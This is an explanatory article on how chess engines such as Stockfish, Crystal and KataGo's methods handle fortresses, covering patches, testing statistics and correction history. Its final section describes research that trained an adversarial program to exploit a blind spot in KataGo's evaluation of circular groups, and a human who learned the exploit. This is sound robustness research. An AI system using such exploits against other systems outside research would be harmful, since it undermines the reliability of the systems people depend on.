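In September 2019, a patch by Nicolet (*Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, 2019) made Stockfish reduce its endgame scores as the no-progress counter rose. In a fortress, the score would drop towards a draw as the pieces shuffled. This may be one reason the engine no longer needed the shuffle extension two months later.

Nicolet also noticed that in the middlegame, after more than four shuffling moves in a row, an engine with an advantage would "panic a little bit" and try to push a pawn or exchange a piece. Nicolet considered this useful because the search would find the consequences of those moves earlier.

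The next patch followed a tournament game that Stockfish spoiled close to the fifty-move limit by reusing scores stored when the move counter was much lower. The patch, which joergoster (2020) describes in *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848*, stops the search from using stored scores to cut a line short once the counter reaches 90 plies. This may slow the engine down, but only near the limit.

Another patch dealt with pawn moves and captures, which reset the counter and can't be taken back. A player who has shuffled for a long time may choose one just to avoid the draw. Next Chess Move's *Extend irreversible moves* describes a rule that searches such a move two plies deeper if the counter is high and an earlier search found the move best. Two plies is unusually large for an extension, but the move resets the counter, so the rule can rarely apply twice in the same line and can't trap the search in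 a loop.

The developers later removed this rule, but SFisGOD (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200808-0633*, restored it "for fortress keeping" in August 2020, the same month Stockfish gained its neural network. The rule had stopped helping with the hand-written evaluator but helped again with the network. It can also help a defender, because a careless pawn move or capture can open the barrier.

### Two evaluators in one engine

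At first, Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluator alongside the network. The network was more accurate but slower, so Stockfish used the hand-written evaluator whenever one side was far enough ahead in material to make the result look obvious. This saved time in most positions, but the engine was using its less accurate evaluator in the kind of position where fortresses occur.

Two patches used the no-progress counter to correct this. The first, in Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses*, raised the material lead needed for the hand-written evaluator as the counter rose. If the attacker kept shuffling, the engine eventually switched to the network. The network was slower, but this way it was used for possible fortresses without slowing down the rest of the search.

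The second patch, from June 2021, made Stockfish make the switch sooner. According to Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker*, the hand-written evaluation "is just bad" in some fortresses. The change was meant to make Stockfish spend less time on lines that lead into a fortress and more on lines that matter.

These patches could help only if the network scored the fortress more accurately than the hand-written evaluator did. They also had no effect when the engine first encountered a position with the counter at zero, unless its search included a long enough stretch of shuffling.

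### Damping by the no-progress counter

Between those two patches, *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220* (Nicolet, 2021) gave the attacker a small bonus for keeping more pawns on the board. This made closed positions more likely, which increased the risk of shuffling without progress. To reduce that risk, the patch also lowered the evaluation steadily as the counter rose, so that the engine would look at pawn breakthroughs sooner.

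Stockfish still does this. The formula, as syzygy (2025) quotes it in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, is

v − v × n/212,

where v is the evaluation and n is the no-progress counter. At 90 plies, 1 − 90/212, or about 58%, of the score remains, so a score of +7 becomes about +4. On Stockfish's current scale, +4 still means a win with a probability above 99.99%. Even at 100 plies the formula keeps 53% of the score. It can therefore lower a score to +1, which stands for a 50% chance of winning, only if the score was below about +1.9 to begin with.

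The engine applies the formula to the positions at the end of its lines, where the counter may be much higher than at the start. Suppose the counter starts at zero and the evaluator gives every position in a fortress +7. If every line consists of shuffling, a search to depth 40 returns 7 × (1 − 40/212), or about +5.7. The minimax floor therefore falls slowly as the search deepens. But an attacker who has a harmless pawn move can restore most of the score by playing it near the end of the line.

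As a result, a modern Stockfish score in a fortress may fall slightly with depth instead of staying flat. A falling score doesn't prove that the position is drawn, because the score can also fall in a won position when the search finds only quiet moves.

### Why the damping stops at about half

Nicolet's version went down to zero at 100 plies. The developers later adjusted the formula with an automatic tuning program that played games with slightly different constants, which produced a reduction of about half. According to syzygy, further tuning over several years left that result largely unchanged.

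Syzygy suggested that stronger damping might hurt an engine that is slowly improving its position rather than shuffling. Suppose the engine has a sound winning plan, a score of +5 and a counter of 60. It could push a pawn, which would reset the counter but lower the score to +3. If damping went all the way to zero, the slow plan would be worth only 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the engine would push the pawn. With the current formula, the plan is worth about 3.6, so the engine continues with it.

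If stronger damping turned one win in 500 games into a draw, the engine would lose about 0.7 Elo points, twice what it would gain by saving half a point from a fortress in one game in 1,000. The tuning program uses only game results, so it would select the weaker damping even though this makes the scores of fortresses less accurate.

Hamster (2025) had opened the same discussion by complaining that engines still report a large advantage in fortresses when the counter is at 80 or 90. The programmer chrisw replied that a search of a few milliseconds should reach the draw from there. If so, the damping matters mostly at lower counts, where the draw is too far ahead for the search to reach.

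Chrisw also objected that the formula gives the wrong value at 100 plies, where the position is a draw, and proposed damping that starts slowly and then speeds up. Another programmer, Rasmus Althoff, leaves scores unchanged for 40 plies and then lowers them steadily to 10%. The table shows how each rule changes a score of +7.

| Counter | Nicolet's rule, to zero | Current rule | Althoff's rule | Chrisw's proposal |
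|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Chrisw's proposal would interfere less with slow winning plans, but nobody in the discussion reported testing it in Stockfish. Syzygy pointed out that the tuning had compared only straight-line rules, so a curve might do better. Althoff said the choice was more about style than Elo.

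In H. G. Muller's experience, making engines aware of the fifty-move draw lowered their Elo. When an engine that evaluates its position as winning detects the coming draw, it makes silly sacrifices to avoid it and often loses. Muller's own engine, Joker, has 25 moves to win or exchange material, after which it switches to an evaluator that rewards pawn pushes more. If neither approach works within 50 moves, Muller would rather have the engine accept the draw, because its failure to make progress is better evidence than its evaluation.

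### What the tests measure

According to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*, Stockfish's developers test patches on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. A patch passes or fails based on its results in games, and Fishtest doesn't check whether the engine's scores are right.

In the match of very long games that VandeVondele's random draw scores passed, the new version won 4,512 games, lost 4,284 and drew 22,993. It scored 50.36% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 2.5 Elo. The same calculation gives these results for the other patches:

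| Patch | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw scores (2018) | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Shuffle extension, basic form (May 2019) | | | +1.4 and +1.8 |
| Lower endgame scores while shuffling (September 2019) | +4.2 | +2.9 | |
| Shuffle extension removed (November 2019) | +3.3 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Stored scores ignored near the limit (January 2020) | −0.5 | 0.0 | |
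| Deeper search of late irreversible moves (August 2020) | +8.7 | +2.9 | |
| More use of the network while shuffling | +1.2 | +1.8 | |
| Damping and a bonus for pawns (January 2021) | +2.0 | +0.9 | |
| Faster switch to the network (June 2021) | +1.4 | +0.9 and +2.1 | |

The January 2021 patch needed almost 200,000 long games to pass testing, and 93% of them were drawn, according to Next Chess Move's *Improve play for closed positions*.

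These are rough estimates. The +8.7 comes from 5,352 games and has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. Fishtest also stops a match once the result is clear enough, so it is more likely to stop during a lucky run, which tends to exaggerate the gains of successful patches. Stockfish seemed to gain strength when the developers kept the shuffle extension in May and again when they removed it in November. The engine had changed in between, and the second gain, +1.1, has a margin of error of about 2 points.

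The decision rule makes it hard for a patch to pass if it helps only in rare positions. Before each match, the developers set a lower and an upper value for the patch's gain in Elo. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how likely they would be under each value. It accepts the patch when the upper value makes them about 19 times as likely as the lower one, and rejects it when the reverse is true. If the limits are a and b and the patch's true gain is e, its chance of passing is roughly

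1 / (1 + 19^h), where h = (a + b − 2e) / (b − a).

In August 2020, the limits were −0.5 and 1.5 for short games and 0.25 and 1.75 for long ones. A patch that saved half a point in one game in a thousand would be worth about 0.35 Elo. It would pass the short test 39% of the time and the long test 7%, so it would pass both about once in 35 attempts. The patches that did pass probably helped in many ordinary positions too, like Nicolet's change to the middlegame.

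Patches that remove code face an easier test. To remove the shuffle extension, MichaelB7 needed results more consistent with a gain of 1 point than a loss of 3. The developers have good reason to prefer simple code, but this test makes it easy to remove a rule that solves a few fortresses and has almost no effect on ordinary games. MichaelB7 guarded against this by checking the four drawn positions separately.

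Another weakness of Fishtest as a test for fortresses is that both players are versions of Stockfish with nearly the same evaluator. If the defender also evaluates a fortress as lost, it may avoid the moves that lead to it, and then the attacker loses no points for its wrong evaluation.

The method hasn't changed much since 2018. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) reports only game results for the August 2026 tests of a new network, which gained about 1.0 and 1.7 Elo points in its two longest matches.

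### Correction history

The earlier patches use the counter as a sign that something may be wrong, while correction history uses the search's results. Its inventor, who wrote the engine Caissa, relied on the fact that an evaluator tends to make similar mistakes in similar positions. An engine author's guide on Lichess gives positions with the same pawn structure as an example of similar positions.

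The method has four steps:

1. The engine calculates the static evaluation of a position.
2. It searches the position and compares the backed-up value with the static evaluation.
3. It stores the difference under a key that identifies the pawn structure, giving more weight to deeper searches.
4. When it meets another position with the same pawn structure, it adds the stored correction to the static evaluation.

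In simplified form, if c is the correction stored for a pawn structure, the engine updates it by the rule

c ← c + w × (backed-up value − static evaluation),

where w grows with the search depth. If the static evaluation is +5, the search finds a draw and w is 0.1, the correction becomes −0.5. The engine then scores the next position with the same pawns at +4.5 instead of +5.

Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes Stockfish's first version of correction history. This version ignored some results that depended on a capture, presumably because they reflected the piece about to be captured more than the pawn structure. The largest correction allowed was 32 of the engine's internal units, a small fraction of a pawn, and no single update could exceed half of that. Corrections this small could not turn +5 into a draw, but they could affect the choice between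 moves with nearly equal scores. The change gained 1.2 Elo in short games and 1.6 in long ones.

In September 2024, the developers also began to store corrections under other features. *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543* (Xu, 2024) added a table based on the number of pieces of each kind. Eight days later, *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (Xu, 2024) added three more tables. One used the positions of the kings, rooks and queens, another the kings, knights and bishops, and the third all of one side's pieces except pawns. The later patch gained about 4 Elo in short games and 9 in long ones, far more than most of the fortress patches.

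The developers have since simplified the system. Novák (2025) removed the table for kings, rooks and queens in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*. By May 2026, a unified table had replaced several separate ones (tobi437a, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1642*).

Stockfish normally runs several searches of the same position at once, and each used to store its own corrections. anematode (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, replaced these separate stores with a shared table, so that each search can use corrections from the others. With 64 searches running at once, this gained about 5 Elo in one match.

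### When there is something to correct

A fortress seems ideal for this method because its pawns don't move. In the earlier example of a queen and king shuffling in front of a barrier, all 4,800 positions have the same pawn structure. If the search reaches a draw in one part of the fortress, the engine can lower its evaluation of the other positions without searching each one as deeply.

This can happen when the attacker has only a few free squares and soon has to repeat a position, or when the counter is already high. It can also happen when the evaluator is wrong in only part of the fortress. If the evaluator gives +5 with the queen on one side of the board and +1 on the other, a search that forces the queen across will find a difference and store it.

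If the evaluator scores every position +5 and the search ends long before the draw, the backed-up value is also +5. The difference between the evaluation and the backed-up value is zero, so there is no correction to store, just as training with the Bellman equation had nothing to correct. Sharing corrections between 64 searches doesn't help if they all return the same wrong value.

Even if the evaluator gives +5 throughout 20 plies of shuffling, damping should make the value at the end about 0.5 lower than at the start. Correction history can then lower the evaluation of other positions with the same pawns. But a slow winning plan produces the same difference, so the engine may also lower its evaluation of a won position.

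A correction can also affect positions it doesn't fit. Suppose the search proves that a queen can't pass a certain barrier and stores a correction that lowers the score for that pawn structure. With an additional knight, the attacker might break through, but the correction still applies because the pawns are the same. The tables based on other pieces may offset this, because they distinguish the two positions.

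Stockfish also uses the size of the corrections as a measure of uncertainty. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, made the engine less likely to discard a line when the correction was large. Viren6 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250112-2036*, used the correction's size to decide when to search certain moves much deeper. That patch lost 4.4 Elo in short games but passed testing in extremely long ones, so an extra check that takes too much time in a quick game may help in a long analysis. But in a fortress with a flat score the correction is small, so neither patch would add extra search.

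### KataGo's version

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, uses a similar method with Monte Carlo tree search. KataGo's documentation calls it subtree value bias correction. Whenever the search has looked beyond a position, the program calculates

error = network's value − average value of the positions searched after it.

The program groups positions by the last two moves and by the pattern of stones in the five-by-five area around the last one. The key also includes which of those stones the opponent could capture next, and any point where the rules temporarily forbid a move. For each group, the program averages the errors, giving more weight to positions with more visits, and then uses

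corrected value = network's value − 0.35 × average error.

Suppose the network values a certain sequence of moves at 0.80 each time it appears, but deeper search keeps finding about 0.50. The average error is 0.30, so KataGo corrects the value to 0.80 − 0.35 × 0.30, or about 0.70. If the same sequence comes up elsewhere in the tree, KataGo can apply the correction before searching it there.

The developers estimated the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points, far more than Stockfish got from any one of its correction tables. The comparison is approximate because the games, searches and testing conditions differ. KataGo's documentation suggests that the method works because it stores errors rather than values. The network still evaluates the whole board, and the correction applies only to a local sequence that the network repeatedly misevaluates.

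KataGo has the same limitation as Stockfish, since its error measurement relies on deeper positions having more accurate values. If the network gives 0.95 both before and after the search but the true value is 0.5, the measured error is zero.

The program's network also predicts how much the value will change over roughly the next six turns, and the search gives less weight to values with a large predicted change. According to the documentation, the predicted change is low in calm positions and rises when a fight breaks out. A chess fortress would count as calm because its value stays the same from move to move. A chess program that used this method might therefore give the fortress's wrong value more weight than usual.

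### Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19

Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is the first version for which the developers singled out fortresses as an area of improvement. In the announcement, they write that correction history and other changes to the search together allow the engine to evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". The announcement doesn't include a figure, a list of positions or the number of false alarms. The gain of up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 covers all the changes, including a new network that receives information about threatened pieces.

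The developers may well be right, since correction history can help in fortresses where the search reaches some draws. But the announcement doesn't show how often that happens, or whether the engine now also scores some won positions too low.

The developers changed the evaluator again for Stockfish 19, released in September 2026. According to the release announcement, they added inputs for pairs of pawns, which might help the network recognise a locked pawn chain. They also removed a second, smaller network because it had performed poorly in some positions. The new version gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, but the announcement doesn't mention fortresses.

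Stockfish's training data may matter more. In June 2021, Stockfish began using a network trained on data from Leela Chess Zero, and the Leela project's *The importance of open data* (2021) welcomed the change. The project had released the data under an open licence so that others could use it. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

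This lets Stockfish learn about fortresses that its own search can't solve. In the game where Stockfish scored Leela's fortress at +7, the larger Leela network gave the attacker an expected score of about 0.60, or roughly +0.7 on Stockfish's current scale. Training Stockfish on that position with Leela's score would push its evaluation much closer to a draw.

The volume of data also helps. If one training position in a million is a fortress, 100 billion positions still contain 100,000 of them. But the games may include only a few kinds of fortress, and AlphaZero's results on the Penrose positions show that a network can learn one kind without recognising another. Stockfish's network may also be too small to learn everything Leela's much larger one has learned, and the new scores pass on any errors in Leela's evaluations.

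No independent test of either version on fortresses seems to have been published. Uski's forum thread *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, from September 2026, compared versions on a different skill, finding forced checkmates. In one position, where White has all the usual pieces and Black has only a king and a queen, Stockfish 19 found a checkmate in 11 moves after 15 seconds. That is a good result, but every mate-solving position contains a win for the search to find.

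A first test would take less than two hours per version, at two minutes for each of the 53 positions from *Diversifying AI*, and the results could be compared with Stockfish 15's 42.3%. Because most of those positions are draws, the test would also need similar ones in which the attacker can break through.

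## Crystal: an engine built to recognise fortresses

Fishtest passes changes that win games, so code that only improves the analysis of rare positions has little chance of getting into Stockfish. In August 2019, Joseph Ellis published Crystal, a separate engine with such code. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Crystal* page, it is a modified version of Stockfish that includes fortress detection. It also skips and shortens fewer lines than Stockfish does, to avoid some rare blind spots. Since September 2020 it has been able to evaluate positions with a neural network. Crystal did better than Stockfish 15 on the 53 test positions from *Diversifying AI*.

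### Following a cycle to its end

zamar (2010), in *Funny fortress position*, posted a position from a game that Stockfish had played against itself. Ten years later, Ellis explained Crystal's method in the same forum thread.

Crystal extends lines that end in what Ellis calls a "trivial game cycle". Ellis didn't define the term, but it presumably means that the players can return to an earlier position by moving their pieces back and forth. Most engines would stop such a line at the search horizon and evaluate the position there. Crystal keeps searching until it reaches a cutoff, a point where further search is unnecessary, such as a draw by repetition. It does this in full only on the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides found so far. In other lines it extends cycles only at shallow depths, because following all of them would take too long.

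The code also changes the static evaluation, though Ellis gave no formula in the thread. The minimax floor holds only while the attacker can stay among positions with a high evaluation, so if the engine lowers its evaluation once play stops making progress, the floor falls too.

In zamar's position, White has a queen against a rook and a bishop. Three white pawns are locked against three black ones on the left side of the board, and White has a fourth pawn in front of Black's king. In 2010 Stockfish scored the position at +4 for White. Michael Byrne, who had removed Stockfish's shuffle extension three months earlier, analysed the position in February 2020 with Black Diamond, another modified Stockfish that includes Ellis's code. Black was to move in his analysis, so White had apparently made one more move. The table gives the scores from White's side.

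| Depth | White's lead in pawns | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3.79 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 1.05 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 17.90 |

The no-progress counter was near zero, so a 15-ply search was unlikely to reach the fifty-move draw. The line Black Diamond printed at depth 16 is five plies long and doesn't repeat a position, so the zero score may have come from a changed evaluation or a longer line that the engine didn't print.

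The drop from +4 to zero overstates what Ellis's code achieved, because the two scores come from engines ten years apart. A fairer comparison would use the version of Stockfish that Byrne built Black Diamond on. The zero also doesn't prove the position is a draw. The position has 12 pieces, too many for a tablebase, so calling it a fortress still depends on human judgement.

### A fortress at the edge of the search

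Louis Zulli objected that detection by search comes too late when the fortress appears at the end of a line. A search that begins in the middlegame may have no depth left there, so it has to rely on the static evaluation. If that evaluation is about +5 instead of zero, the defender's engine won't steer towards the draw. Zulli thought the greatest weakness of engines was their bad evaluation of positions with slightly too many pieces for a tablebase, because searches from the early middlegame now often reach such positions.

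Ellis answered that nobody has a perfect evaluator, but that an engine can still extend the search at the end of a line. In Crystal, a line can't end in a trivial cycle without a definite result. Ellis said the method might not be perfect but knew of nothing that worked better.

That reply covers lines in which the shuffling has already started. But at Schilde, a pawn move closed the last gap in the barrier. Since pawns can't move back, no earlier position could recur after it, and a search that stopped there would have no cycle to extend. Black Diamond needed 15 plies to reach an evaluation of zero even with the fortress already on the board. If a middlegame search came to the same fortress after 20 plies, it might have to follow that line for about 35 plies in total.

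Crystal's focus on the principal variation probably also helps attackers more than defenders. If an attacker's engine overrates a fortress, it will choose the line leading there. That line then becomes the principal variation, where Crystal extends cycles in full. A defender's engine scores the same line as lost, so if another move scores better, the engine may drop the line before any extension shows that it is a draw.

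Cycles can also take a long time to appear. Fierz (2021), in *Fortress detection?*, described a fortress in checkers where the stronger side has seven kings and so many free squares that the program's repetition check never applies. Another forum user counted 437 million possible move sequences over the next ten plies. H. G. Muller suggested reducing the score quickly once the no-progress counter passes a fairly low limit. Fierz doubted that this would be enough, because earlier in the game the stronger side still had two ordinary pieces to promote. Their moves would reset the counter three or four times, so the search would need about 50 plies. Many winning endings in checkers also involve long king manoeuvres, which the rule would wrongly penalise as shuffling.

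### Playing the position out

In zamar's thread, Uri Blass proposed a much slower kind of evaluation. Stockfish would play the position out against itself at a fixed depth, and if the game ended in a draw, the score would move towards zero. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Fortress* page lists a January 2018 post by Blass with the same idea.

A play-out can reach the fifty-move draw because it follows a single game instead of a whole tree. At a fifth of a second per move, 100 plies take 20 seconds, while a search to depth 100 could take 26 years by the earlier estimate with a branching factor of 1.5. But 20 seconds is far too long for an evaluator that a search calls millions of times a second. Blass therefore suggested using the play-out as a separate check that a score of +4 really means a win.

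The user Ovyron suggested giving this job to one processor core out of four. With the same branching factor, losing a quarter of the search speed would reduce the search depth by about 0.7 plies.

Ovyron also pointed out the idea's main weakness, which is that every play-out may end in a draw because the engine keeps missing the only winning move. Rybka, for example, didn't recommend the winning pawn push to g4 in Guid and Bratko's position even at depth 30, so it might well have drawn that position every time. Repeating the play-out helps only if the engine's mistakes vary, because ten draws that all come from missing the same move are no better evidence than one. An engine that missed the win at random half the time would draw ten games in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

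Blass replied that the engine could combine play-outs with an ordinary search. The search would try the move that breaks the fortress, and the play-out from there would end in a win. This works if the search is deep enough to include that move and the engine can win the position that follows. But with 30 legal moves in each position, running one 20-second play-out after each move takes ten minutes, and running one after every reply to those moves would take five hours without pruning.

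If the engine repeatedly draws against itself from a position it scores at +4, the score is a bad forecast of its results, even if a perfect player could win.

A play-out can also make a drawn position look lost, because the defender may fail to hold it. In *is this a fortress?*, the programmer Erin Dame asked about a position in which White has a rook and a knight against a queen. Byrne had both sides played by Honey, another modified Stockfish with Ellis's code, and Black won. Muller objected that White had left the fortress for no reason and blundered a pawn, and he doubted that the fortress code was much good.

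Dame also had Stockfish 10 defend against the older Stockfish 7. White lost again, after giving up a pawn almost immediately. Neither game was a good test of the fortress, since White didn't try to keep it intact.

Dame learned more by playing White against Stockfish 8 and trying to hold the barrier. Black's queen repeatedly forced positions where any White move weakened the defence. Black won a pawn this way, and eventually White's king could no longer move back and forth safely. Dame came to think the position was not a fortress. So a win for the attacker is convincing only if the defender tries to hold the barrier. A draw is convincing only if the attacker seriously tries to break it, so it would make sense to give the attacker more thinking time.

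### Crystal's playing strength

In *Crystal Update*, Ellis (posting as jhellis3, 2020) reported no apparent loss of strength from a set of changes that included a small adjustment to the fortress code. Ellis gave no match results and seems to have compared the new version with earlier ones, not with Stockfish.

In December 2023, Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List*, a hobbyist's list, rated Stockfish 16 at 3790, Crystal 6 at 3779 and Crystal 7 at 3772. The 18-point gap between Stockfish 16 and Crystal 7 would give Stockfish about 52.6% of the points in a match.

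The list gives no margins of error, but Crystal 7's score of 87% in 1,398 games suggests a margin of roughly 20 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Stockfish 16 was rated 18 points lower on the same list when it ran through Wine, which runs Windows software on other systems. The newest development version of Stockfish was 55 points ahead of Crystal 7, but some of that lead may have come from improvements that Ellis hadn't yet added to Crystal. These ratings don't rule out a small loss of strength, and they can't show how much of any loss is due to the fortress code.

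The same uncertainty applies to Crystal's advantage on the 53 test positions, because Crystal also prunes less than Stockfish. TalkChess' *Crystal 8* (2024) has an example of how much pruning can matter. In a chess problem from 1905, White can force checkmate in five moves. Carl Bicknell reported that a new development version of Stockfish failed to find the mate within five minutes, even on a cluster running 2,400 threads. Crystal 8 found it within a few seconds, and Monarch, an engine rated below 2,000, needed less than one second. The mate has nothing to do with fortresses, so fortress detection can't explain the difference.

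### Why a main engine might leave the code out

False alarms can easily cancel the few rating points that a fortress detector gains. Suppose one side gets a large lead in 300 games out of 1,000, and 299 of those positions are wins and one is a fortress. If the detector saves half a point in the fortress but turns one of the 299 wins into a draw, the engine gains nothing. The detector therefore has to spoil fewer than about 0.3% of the wins to improve results, and the time it takes to run lowers that limit further.

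Crystal has also scored at least one apparently winning position as nearly level. In *Bug in Crystal ?*, Lejeune reported that the May 2020 version gave White about +0.40 for a rook check but +96 once White had played it. Before the check, the engine had searched 473 million positions and still scored the move at +0.35. The fortress code may not have been the cause, but an engine with special rules for draws needs testing on won positions as well as on fortresses.

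Correctly recognising a fortress can also have a drawback. From depth 19 on, the line Black Diamond printed for zamar's position has White giving up the extra pawn almost at once. If all of White's moves score zero, the scores don't favour keeping the pawn or setting the defender problems. Against an opponent that might make a mistake, an engine that wrongly evaluates the position as winning may keep up the pressure and win more often.

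Developers face the same choice with other wrong evaluations. In *A bizarre evaluation*, Komodo developer Larry Kaufman (posting as lkaufman) discussed a position that both Komodo and Stockfish misjudged by at least two pawns. Either engine could correct the score by giving much less weight to king safety, but Kaufman expected this to lose a great deal of Elo. A fortress detector affects far fewer positions than a general change to king safety, so it should lose less Elo, but it can also gain less.

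Bicknell's solution was to use Stockfish for normal play and Crystal or Black Diamond for difficult tactics. Someone analysing a single position has time to run a second engine for a few minutes, and a small loss in playing strength hardly matters for that purpose.

A separate engine such as Crystal also has to be maintained. Later in the TalkChess thread, Ellis reported that Crystal had become significantly weaker after taking in newer Stockfish code. Ellis suspected a mistake in Crystal, but another possibility was that the two searches now differed so much that Stockfish's finely tuned settings no longer suited Crystal. Finding new settings would take more time and computing power than Ellis had. By comparison, a single patch in 2026 needed 58,478 games to pass two of Stockfish's tests.

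Ellis released Crystal 9 in 2025, more than a year after Crystal 8. It scored 53% in a 500-game match against a development version of Crystal from December 2024, a lead of 21 Elo points with a margin of error of 21 points. Ellis was unsure whether there would be another version, because Stockfish was changing quickly and there was less and less time to keep up.

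## KataGo and the circular groups it believes are safe

Fortresses are too rare to make an engine lose many points, but an opponent who knows where an evaluator goes wrong can try to cause the mistake in every game. Researchers did this to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained a program that loses to amateurs but won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human.

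In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

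In the attack on KataGo, the attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses a large part of the board at once.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained a program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its tree search came to one of KataGo's turns, it chose the reply using the probabilities from KataGo's policy. The researchers therefore needed to run KataGo's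 network on any position, but they didn't use its weights.

The adversary started with a small, random network that would have lost every game to the full KataGo. It first played early versions of KataGo that used no search and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the newest network, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. A visit is one pass of the tree search, equivalent to one of Leela's simulations.

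The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Just before these passes, KataGo's evaluator estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%. The researchers stopped the attack with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and it discovered the circular-group attack.

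Its training took about 14% of the computing power that the researchers estimated for KataGo's, and about one million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version trained with roughly half as much computing power already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

### Win rates and the amount of search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games. The researchers estimate that KataGo is stronger than the best humans once it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

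| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

On the Elo scale, the adversary's lead fell from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to 160 at 10 million, so KataGo gained about 40 points each time its search doubled. For ordinary games, Wang and colleagues estimated that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds 834 points, or nearly 150 per doubling. The comparison is rough because the second figure is an extrapolation for an older network, and because the largest searches ran on up to 1,024 threads, which makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker. Even so, extra search seems to have helped much less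 against this opponent than it normally does.

Some of KataGo's gain came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search, so it sometimes delayed a capture and KataGo escaped. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and a Go expert on the team found that it had been winning five of them. When the researchers had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Winning those games would have raised its score from 82% to 92%.

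The expert also tested KataGo with more search on single positions. He took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

Those positions came from an early adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. For a harder test, the researchers took five positions from games that an adversary had won against KataGo with one million visits, and had KataGo search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

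The adversary had probably learned to set traps further ahead. In 25 of the early adversary's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 of the final adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Search deep enough to defeat one attacker may therefore be too shallow against an attacker that has trained against deeper search.

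KataGo also misjudged the ring more often than win rates indicate. In the ten of the adversary's losses that the expert studied, the adversary had always completed the ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, the adversary failed to make a capture that was available immediately or on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning.

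### KataGo's estimate during a lost game

In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme, although its network was much smaller. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate stayed high even many moves after the position could no longer be saved.

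One game that Wang and colleagues analyse shows how long this misjudgment can last. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20 the adversary began the small group that would form the inside of the ring, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo had simple ways to save them, which the researchers think even someone with a few months' experience might have found. After that move KataGo couldn't save the stones, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

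For much of that game, a high estimate was correct about the position, since KataGo would have won with best play. It was still a bad forecast, because KataGo wasn't going to find the saving move. After move 189, it was wrong about the position as well. In a fortress, a winning score is wrong about the position from the start.

### Winning by hand

People can learn the attack by studying the adversary's games. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, report that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of the team, beat KataGo in 2022 without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

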